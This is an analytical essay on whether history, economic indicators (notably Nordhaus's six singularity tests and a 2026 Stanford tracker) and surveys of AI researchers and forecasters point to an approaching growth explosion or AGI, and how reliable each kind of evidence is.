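Past data only weakly constrain the year in which a fitted curve reaches infinity, because a later date combined with a higher exponent gives nearly the same curve. When Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000, a singularity in 2030 required an exponent of 0.88, one in 2040 required 1.01, and one in 2050 required 1.14. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, they found both population and economic growth consistent with 2052, give or take ten years. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100. Output data can give a much earlier date. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 1972 to world output from 1000 to 1955. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years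 was therefore far too narrow, since he assumed that his type of curve was right and would continue.

If population follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, then 1 divided by the population falls in a straight line towards zero. To test this, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The line was nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and would reach zero in 2030 if extended. But before 1700 it was only about a quarter as steep, and the curve he fitted to that period reaches infinity in 3130. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) similarly finds that von Foerster's curve fits best over about 290 years of the industrial era, and that population has followed a different pattern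 for the past six decades.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single hyperbola describes all of history. Yakovenko's own extrapolation has also done poorly. He replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, which the UN's count has already passed. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but even starting from his 2023 figure of 8.06 billion, the population would pass the peak within three years at the present growth of about 70 million a year.

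### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

A curve needs a cause before anyone should extend it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, in a paper that took the population series back a million years. His model has two main assumptions:

- Everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone else can then use it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
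- Better technology produces more food, and people have more surviving children until the average person is back near subsistence. Population therefore rises with technology.

Let *A* be the level of technology and *N* the number of people. In the simplest version, one can choose units so that *N* = *A*. If the growth rate of *A* is *gN*, where *g* is a constant, then

d*N*/d*t* = *g* · *N*².

The square makes growth hyperbolic, and the result is von Foerster's formula with an exponent of exactly 1.

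Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which was the largest, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the first assumption without relying on a smooth curve through ancient data, but the regions are few and also differed in climate, crops and animals.

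Living standards rose above subsistence as population grew. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) treats output per person above subsistence as proportional to population between the years 1 and 1973. In this model, doubling the population quadrupled the total surplus, so total output accelerated even more than population did.

Falling birth rates broke the loop's second assumption, that extra output leads to more people. As countries grew rich, parents had fewer children, so extra output raised living standards instead of supporting more people who might have ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to reconcile the acceleration of world output growth over 10,000 years with the roughly constant growth in output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. On this account,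 growth accelerated as long as extra output led to more people.

AI could restore the missing link if companies could turn extra output into more AI workers. But history supports this only by analogy, because Kremer's model depends on an additional person's ability to learn almost any job. AI would lack that versatility if people still had to do some research tasks.

### Roodman's random histories

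Wars, plagues and lucky inventions make real history much less regular than Kremer's equation. The economist David Roodman added this randomness to the model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a funder with an interest in AI safety. He used output rather than population because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with four million people producing $400 each a year, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

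In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, *B*, with random shocks that feed into later growth. If *B* is 0, output grows exponentially on average. If *B* is above 0, output reaches infinity in a finite time. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, so growth becomes 46% faster each time output doubles.

Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one that started in 10,000 BCE, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. For histories that start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047. The 95% confidence range for that median, not for the date of the explosion, is 16 years either way. Both this range and Roodman's result that the chance of never exploding is 1 in 10^69 assume that the model is correct, and the latter should not be treated as a real probability.

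Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, the errors would not cluster like this. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

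Roodman did not present 2047 as a forecast. In the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. An explosion can then end in collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability rather than steady growth, and that the range of plausible futures is wide.

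### How much of the ancient data is guesswork

All these curves depend on figures for periods with almost no records of population or output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined newer archaeological data, including radiocarbon dates, which can indicate how many people lived in a region at different times. He found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend, and thought the best-founded series were weak evidence against it. In his view, a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well.

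Much depends on the population estimate for the year 1, which is a guess. The table uses assumed populations of 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE and 440 million in 1500, and compares three published estimates for the year 1.

| Population in year 1 | Average doubling time before | Average doubling time from 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,900 years | 1,100 years |
| 231 million | 1,800 years | 1,600 years |
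| 300 million | 1,700 years | 2,700 years |

With the lowest estimate, growth sped up a great deal. With the highest, it slowed down.

Christiano, who commented on the paper at length, accepted that the data for these centuries are too uncertain to show a trend, but pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against smooth acceleration. He did not trust the radiocarbon data either, because changes in how people live also affect how much they leave behind for archaeologists. He thought continuous acceleration fitted well after 1500, when the figures are better. A model with a series of jumps needs a separate growth rate for each period and a date for each change, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

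In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (*B* = 1). Roodman's own estimate of *B*, 0.55, also leads to infinity, but more slowly. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be in the past. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls accelerating growth a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to the data in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes.

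Garfinkel is right about the ancient figures, and Yakovenko later found a break around 1700, which also counts against a single smooth law. The acceleration from 1700 to the mid-twentieth century is much better established. The good evidence therefore covers a few centuries and a single industrialisation.

### Hanson's growth modes

Even if past growth came in distinct jumps, another explosion would still be possible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes history as a series of exponential growth modes. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives his doubling times for the world economy as roughly 250,000 years before farming, 900 years with farming, and 15 years since the Second World War.

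The move to farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and the move to industry made it another 60 times as fast. A third jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Roodman notes that Hanson's own extrapolation, from 2000, gave a doubling time of days or weeks, and that the same reasoning would then predict another jump within days, with doublings measured in seconds. A history of sudden jumps can therefore suggest a singularity, just as a smooth curve can.

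This assumes that the next jump will resemble the previous two, and two cases are very little to generalise from. They cannot establish that there will be a third, and they are even weaker evidence of when it would happen. In 2000 Hanson expected very large changes within a century. Two years earlier, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had put the change about 150 years away, based on a different argument, about the supply of investment capital. The doubling times also do not identify a cause, so someone who expects AI to start the next growth mode needs a separate reason to think so.

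### No acceleration since the middle of the twentieth century

Recent output growth is the clearest evidence that the long-run acceleration in growth has not continued. World output doubled about every 15 years after the Second World War by Hanson's figures, but the latest doubling in Roodman's series took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The World Bank's *GEP June 2025 Foreword* (2025) forecast average growth of only 2.5% a year in the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. At that rate, output would double in 28 years. The sources weight countries differently, so the comparison is rough. Growth in recent decades also came partly from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, and that source of growth ends once they have caught up.

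Roodman's curve requires much faster growth. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output to the power 0.55, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of 0.55 and the current growth rate. For that to happen 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* puts growth in 2025 at 2.7%. Starting the same curve from there moves the singularity to the end of this century. The original curve also has output reaching $500 trillion by 2037, which would take average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

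Roodman answers that growth has slowed before, and that each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation. People who accept Kremer's mechanism have a better answer, because falling birth rates explain why growth stopped accelerating. But if the old feedback loop has stopped, the dates projected from it no longer apply. A new loop based on AI would have its own strength and starting point, which cannot be estimated from ancient population figures.

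Christiano also pointed out that steady growth in one small part of the economy can look like a sudden jump in the total. Suppose automated businesses double their output every two years while everything else grows by 3% a year. When they make up 1% of the economy, they add about 0.4 percentage points to overall growth. About eight years later, they make up 10% and add nearly 4 points. For most of that time, an economist looking only at total output could easily mistake the change for an ordinary boom.

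## Nordhaus's economic tests for an approaching singularity

If automated businesses can grow for years inside an economy that looks ordinary, economists need signs that appear before total output takes off. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize for his work on climate change, proposed six main tests for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). He concluded that the singularity "is not near", echoing the title of Kurzweil's book. He had circulated a first draft in 2015 and a much revised one in 2017. The 2017 draft has the same six main tests as the published article and gives the data for each.

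To make the singularity detectable in national accounts, Nordhaus defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years.

### Why cheap computing is not enough

The price of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Kurzweil and Moravec extended curves like this one to forecast when machines would match the brain. Nordhaus objected that such curves are not evidence about the growth of the whole economy, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". Even if computing were free, people would still need food and housing, and firms would still need labour, energy and materials as well as information.

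Nordhaus thinks the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use roughly 12.5% more computing per worker, so their spending on it rises by about 2.5% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only 8% more, and their relative spending falls by about 2%. In that case, computing matters less to the economy as it gets cheaper, until further progress in it makes almost no difference to growth.

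### Substitution by consumers

Nordhaus first considered what people buy. Suppose they buy only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises by 10% a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, handicrafts take up a growing share of spending and growth slows towards zero, which the economist William Baumol described as a cost disease. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards information and growth rises, which Nordhaus called "cost euphoria". But growth can never exceed 10%, even if people spend everything on information.

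The shift is also slow. With an elasticity of 1.25, a product's share of spending rises from 2%, the share computers had in 2000, to 2.6% after ten years, which is almost exactly what happened. This would have added only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

To test for cost euphoria, Nordhaus compared prices with spending shares in up to 90 categories of American consumption from 1929 on. When he pooled the periods, a product whose relative price fell by 10% typically lost about 2% of its share of spending, so demand was inelastic. The relationship reversed after 1990, but so weakly that it could have been chance. He estimated that shifts in spending had slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

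This result has little to do with computers. In the 2015 draft, for the group of industries with the most reliable figures, leaving out petrol reduces the drag from 0.098 to 0.015 points a year, because people keep buying petrol when its price rises. People also spend more on some services as they get richer, whatever happens to prices. Nordhaus assumed that such income effects were unrelated to price changes, and his estimate would be wrong if the two were related. Still, no plausible correction would turn a slight drag into rapid growth.

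### Substitution by firms

The other route to faster growth is through production, and it has no ceiling. Nordhaus assumed that firms use two inputs. One is information capital, which keeps getting better. He counted everything else as labour. Let *α* be the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, meaning its quantity multiplied by its quality, rises by 1%. Then

growth of output = *α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour.

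In a perfectly competitive economy, *α* is also capital's share of income. If *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*).

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the shares never change. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks as capital becomes more abundant, and output per worker eventually stops growing. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, at a speed that depends greatly on the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4.

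| Elasticity | Increase in effective capital per worker needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or 1 | never happens |
| 1.05 | about 20 million billion times |
| 1.25 | 7,776 times |
| 1.5 | 216 times |
| 2 | 36 times |

Once capital produces nearly everything, output is proportional to effective capital, which is the stock of machines adjusted for their quality. If quality improves by 10% a year, each machine produces 10% more every year. People invest part of that output in new machines, so the stock of machines also grows faster every year. Suppose they save 20% of output, the stock is worth two years' output, and 5% of it wears out annually. Output then grows by 15% a year, with 10% from better quality and 10% from new machines, less 5% for wear. Seven years later, each machine produces twice as much, so new machines add 20% to the stock each year instead of 10%, and output grows by 25%. Growth reaches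 46% after 14 years and 87% after 21.

Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to make sure it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to happen. He assumed a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. The simulated economy looks fairly normal for several decades, but after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart.

The growth rate has no upper limit in this model, but output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus's curve is therefore closer to Kurzweil's double exponential than to Solomonoff's infinity point. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call growth that makes output infinite by a particular date a "Type II" growth explosion. They mostly avoid the word "singularity" because economists use it in several ways.

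Wages also rise in the simulation, because labour is the one input that stays scarce. By year 80 they are growing at 200% a year, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. But if information capital can perfectly replace a group of workers, their pay falls along with the price of the machines. Nordhaus pointed to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a living by adding columns of figures in their heads until mechanical calculators replaced them. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, so everyone else's living standards would depend on who owned the companies and what governments taxed.

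Nordhaus also considered whether physical limits would stop such growth. He thought miniaturisation might avoid them, because the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. That is a good answer for computing, but the energy needed to make steel or heat a house has not fallen by a comparable factor.

### The six tests

The most important test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, because the rest of the mechanism depends on it. Earlier estimates ranged from about 0.7 in American manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries. Nordhaus's own estimate for American business between 1948 and 2014 was 1.08, but it fell to 0.66 when he allowed for technology that steadily favours one input over the other. He judged the test ambiguous. A rise in capital's share may mean that firms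 can easily replace workers with capital, or that technical change was biased in capital's favour, and these explanations cannot be separated using the figures alone.

The elasticity of substitution between information capital and other capital looked more promising. It was above 1 for most kinds of information capital over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but only about 0.6 for computers after 2000. Businesses were buying better computers without spending a larger share of their budgets on them.

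*Rising productivity growth.* Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, rose fastest in the 1950s. From 2000 to 2014 it grew by about 1% a year. Nordhaus called this test "decidedly negative". He warned that a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because many things other than AI can raise productivity.

A rising capital share was one of the two positive results. Capital's share of American income, the part that does not go to workers, was close to 40% and had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At 0.47 points a year, the remaining 40 points would take 85 years, from 2015 to 2100. Nordhaus gave a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to estimate the trend. That margin looks too small, because his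 trend since 1990 was only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate the rise would take two centuries.

He didn't know why the share was rising. His measure of capital income included depreciation, housing and self-employed people's earnings, part of which is pay for their labor, and other economists had attributed much of the rise to housing or measurement errors. His model gives another reason to doubt that automation was the main cause. With an elasticity of 1.25, a rise of 0.47 points a year would have required effective capital per worker to grow nearly 10% a year. Output per worker would then have grown 3.9% a year, far more than it did. Either the elasticity was well above 1.25 or something else was raising capital's share.

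Nordhaus expected an approaching singularity to make the capital stock grow ever faster than output, because information capital should accumulate as it improves. Total private capital instead fell relative to output, by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990 and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. The stock of information equipment rose relative to output, but by less in each period. He counted the test as negative.

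However, this test is poor. In the last stage of Nordhaus's own model, each machine produces 10% more every year, so the ratio of machines to output falls. Even if a machine that is twice as good counts as two, the ratio only rises towards a ceiling. A falling ratio could therefore mean that nothing is happening or that the singularity is well advanced.

*A rising share of information capital.* The 2015 draft has the figures for this second positive result:

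| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Intellectual property, including software | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Both | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Nordhaus calculated that at past growth rates information capital would not reach 80% of the capital stock within a century. If the combined share keeps growing by the same percentage each year as it did between 1960 and 2012, it will reach 80% around 2150. But the 80% in his simulation is capital's share of *income*, and he did not separately calculate how much of the capital *stock* must be information capital before growth takes off. The table supports the conclusion that this is a long way off, but not any particular date. Intellectual property also includes films and drug research, which can expand without computers replacing workers.

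Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official productivity figures failed to capture what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology. If the computers an airline buys are better than statisticians think, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will rise. Nordhaus looked for this effect outside the technology industries between 1987 and 2014 and found no general acceleration in productivity growth.

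Consumers' purchases of information technology are harder to check this way. They made up about 2.5% of the economy, and Nordhaus considered the extreme case in which statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by ten percentage points a year. Both drafts put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points a year, but 2.5% of ten points is 0.25. Understating growth by 0.25 points a year would have hidden a fifth of true productivity growth after 2000, but that is still far too little to hide a singularity, so the test remains negative.

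In the 2017 draft, two tests were weakly positive, one was ambiguous and three were negative. The 2015 draft, which also counted the consumer test, had five negative results out of seven. It included two tests that Nordhaus later dropped. The first was whether the price of capital goods relative to wages was falling at an increasing rate. It had fallen by about 1.5% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. The second was whether wage growth was speeding up. In the economy as a whole, it had slowed from 2% a year in the first period to 1.1% in the second.

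All these results are old. The article appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, and the data files that accompany it, in *Data and Code for* (Nordhaus, 2021), date from 2014 to 2019. Nordhaus last changed the file on capital stocks in June 2014.

### The scoreboard in 2026

Nordhaus hoped that economists would keep a "running scoreboard", and a group led by Erik Brynjolfsson at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now does. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, updated monthly, including versions of three of Nordhaus's six. It leaves out the elasticity and the hidden productivity growth because both are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way it should move.

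| Nordhaus's test | Result in the 2017 draft | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous | Not rated |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive, about 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating capital-output ratio | Negative | Not rated |
| Rising information capital share | Positive, over a century away | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
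| Hidden productivity growth | Negative | Not rated |

Of all twelve indicators, two are strong evidence, four mild and six neutral. The group sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulate what would have happened if it had stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator is strong evidence if its latest one-year average is as high as the top 5% of simulations, and mild evidence if it is in the next 15%. A series that had been rising since long before modern AI can therefore get a high rating just by continuing to rise, as both strong indicators did. The researchers chose this method deliberately because they regard a persistent trend as evidence, but neither strong rating implies that anything changed when AI improved.

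If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve should rate as mild or strong by chance. Six do, but several of them measure closely related things. Small movements can also change a rating. An earlier version of the Stanford tracker listed real interest rates as neutral. They are now listed as mild evidence, although the accompanying description is the same.

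Productivity growth is the most important indicator that has not changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that output per hour and total factor productivity are both still growing at about their recent rates. AI may be raising productivity in some firms while others are still paying for new systems and learning to use them. The gains may also be real but confined to a small part of the economy, or they may just be small.

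Capital's share of income is still on its long upward trend, which is the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. But an investment boom would have the same effect, since companies that sell scarce chips and computing earn high profits whether or not their customers replace any workers. If automation were the main cause, productivity growth should be speeding up too, and it isn't. The growing share of software and research in the capital stock has a similar weakness as evidence, because companies may be investing in AI that never pays off. Electricity generation, another mild indicator, can rise because people buy electric cars.

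Stanford's most useful addition may be its measure of the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. If machines made machines without human help, that share would be 100%. Growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model because information capital produces more information capital. This indicator is closer to that mechanism than capital's share of the whole economy, and it is flat or falling slightly.

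### Where the tests could mislead

Market power can distort the income test because, as Nordhaus acknowledged, capital's share of income equals *α* only under perfect competition. Suppose labour would receive 70% of income in a competitive economy, but firms become powerful enough to charge 10% more than their costs. Labour's share falls to 70/1.1, or about 64%, and the other 6 points look like a rise in capital's share. Nordhaus's trend would take nearly 14 years to produce the same rise, which in this example occurs without machines replacing any workers.

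Nordhaus admitted even more readily that extrapolation is a weakness, calling the projection to 2100 "clearly a primitive exercise". It assumes that the trend will continue, whereas people who expect a singularity predict that it will change. The date is based on the trend from 2000 to 2015, so it can't be used to predict what a new kind of AI would do.

A more serious problem is that the elasticity may change. Economists estimated it from machines that could do some of a worker's tasks and needed people for the rest. An AI that could do the whole job would be a much closer substitute for the worker. Nordhaus noted that reducing the number of pilots in an aircraft from two to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes output per pilot infinite. If most jobs still need people for some part of the work, the statistics may change very little until AI can do that part. He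 recognised that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than people could invent new ones, but his tests cannot measure how close machines are to that point.

His model also leaves out the feedback from AI to AI research, which is central to Good's argument. Capital improves by 10% a year throughout the simulation, no matter how capable the machines become. Nordhaus discussed models in which research speeds up further research, but dismissed them because they assume that ideas do not become harder to find and because productivity growth had not accelerated. The later estimates for AI software suggest that an explosion is possible even if ideas become harder to find, which weakens his first reason.

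Hanson, who thinks a sudden jump in growth is possible, largely accepted the result. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a comment on the 2015 draft, he noted that four of the six supply-side predictions had the wrong sign, and added that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. Nordhaus was less confident about the elasticity and called the evidence on it inconsistent. Hanson praised the paper as a standard for future work, but pointed out that other singularity models are possible and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

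Christiano also thought that the tests counted against a singularity soon. He summarized them as showing that productivity was not accelerating, and that the trends in capital and information technology fitted a singularity only if it was at least a century away. Judging by economic trends alone, he would probably have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at less than 50%, with a meaningful chance of it coming early. He doubted some details of the model, such as the slow growth of physical capital, but did not think they affected the conclusion.

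Asked whether he was abandoning Roodman's projection of an explosion around mid-century, Christiano replied that slow growth tends to be followed by more slow growth, which Roodman had not modelled. He guessed that this would delay an explosion by at least 20 to 40 years. But he agreed with another commenter that Nordhaus's method was not inherently more trustworthy than Roodman's. Nordhaus's method relies on a few decades of data and on stronger assumptions about how technology affects the economy. Progress in AI itself, which these tests do not measure, later changed Christiano's mind about the timing.

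### How much warning the tests would give

Nordhaus established that information technology did not replace other inputs fast enough between 1960 and 2015 to make growth accelerate. Stanford's productivity indicators suggest that this was still true of the American economy in mid-2026. His finding is a sound answer to people, including some of Kurzweil's readers, who infer an economic singularity directly from falling computer prices. He did not establish that AI able to do most jobs is far away, or that growth would stay slow if it arrived. In the published article's introduction, he appropriately calls the finding a "tentative conclusion".

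The introduction also offers "early warning signs", but how much warning they give depends on the elasticity. Suppose that effective capital per worker began to double every year because companies could build AI workers. Capital's share would take about 13 years to rise from 40% to 80% with an elasticity of 1.25, which is long enough for governments to notice and respond, but only about five years with an elasticity of 2. Economists would need several years of data to distinguish the change from a boom in profits, and statisticians revise national income estimates for years after first publishing them. In the faster case, much of the rise would therefore happen before economists agreed that it had begun.

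## Surveys, forecasting panels and financial markets

National accounts only record what has already happened. One can find out sooner whether a transformation is coming by asking well-informed people what they expect, or by inferring investors' expectations from asset prices.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) contacted people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had asked smaller groups nearly the same questions.

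Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not companies adopted it. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
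|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of the obstacles to automation.

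A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked for the chance at fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, gave answers that implied 34 years, or 2057.

The dates themselves therefore deserve little trust. The change between surveys is better evidence, because the wording stayed the same while the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. Even the newer forecast may have been too late, since the same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and it took about three.

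About 300 respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimates of the chance of explosive progress were 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task and 80% within 30 years. None of these three medians had changed since 2016. Researchers may have had a settled view that ChatGPT gave them no reason to revise, or many may have chosen a round number because they had no way to work out a better one. An even chance is at least consistent with later estimates of returns to software research, which fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

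### The surveyed risk of extinction

Grace and colleagues asked three groups about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first group, asked whether future AI advances would cause this, gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. The second, asked whether people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. The third considered only the next 100 years and gave a median of 5%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second group's estimates should have been no higher than the first's. They were probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

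Wording can have a far larger effect on people who know less about the subject. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of other very unlikely events as examples.

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

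The low response rate leaves room for a large bias. On one question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Among everyone contacted, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents would have done the same, to 91%, if all of them would have. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards alarm. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which reduces concern about bias from characteristics they could check, such as where people work, but does not rule out that worried people were keener to answer.

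People who choose to spend an evening or an hour on AI are not typical even of those who know about it, and other samples show how much this could matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a version of the first extinction question before the event began, and its median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey that attracted mostly junior AI professionals, in which three quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance.

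Newer surveys of researchers are harder to compare. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon" (quoted in AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, describes the field as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

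In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion has probably shifted, but the results are not directly comparable because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and some researchers may want to slow only the most advanced systems.

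### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether debate could settle the disagreement about extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the institute brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI or on other dangers, such as nuclear war. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading one another.

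The AI experts and the superforecasters remained far apart. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster's figure, for the period up to 2100, was about 0.4%. (*Expert Opinion* gives 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

The two groups exchanged evidence for months and changed their views little, so they probably disagreed about something more basic, such as how far to trust an argument about an event with no precedent. Their forecasting records do not help much in choosing between them, because the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The organisers also could not reward anyone for being right about extinction.

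### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

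The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it does not happen by 2100, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in about 2057, far later than Hassabis's estimate of two to three years.

The experts seemed less cautious when asked how important AI would become. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 it would matter at least as much as agriculture, on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. But their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. Some may think AI could rival agriculture without meeting the strict definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians.

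The panel had answered the question about importance once before, in summer 2025. Over the next nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale and the experts' by 0.20, which halved the gap between them. Watching AI improve apparently did more to bring the two groups together than arguing had. The superforecasters also had more to correct, as Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they and the public had underestimated recent progress the most.

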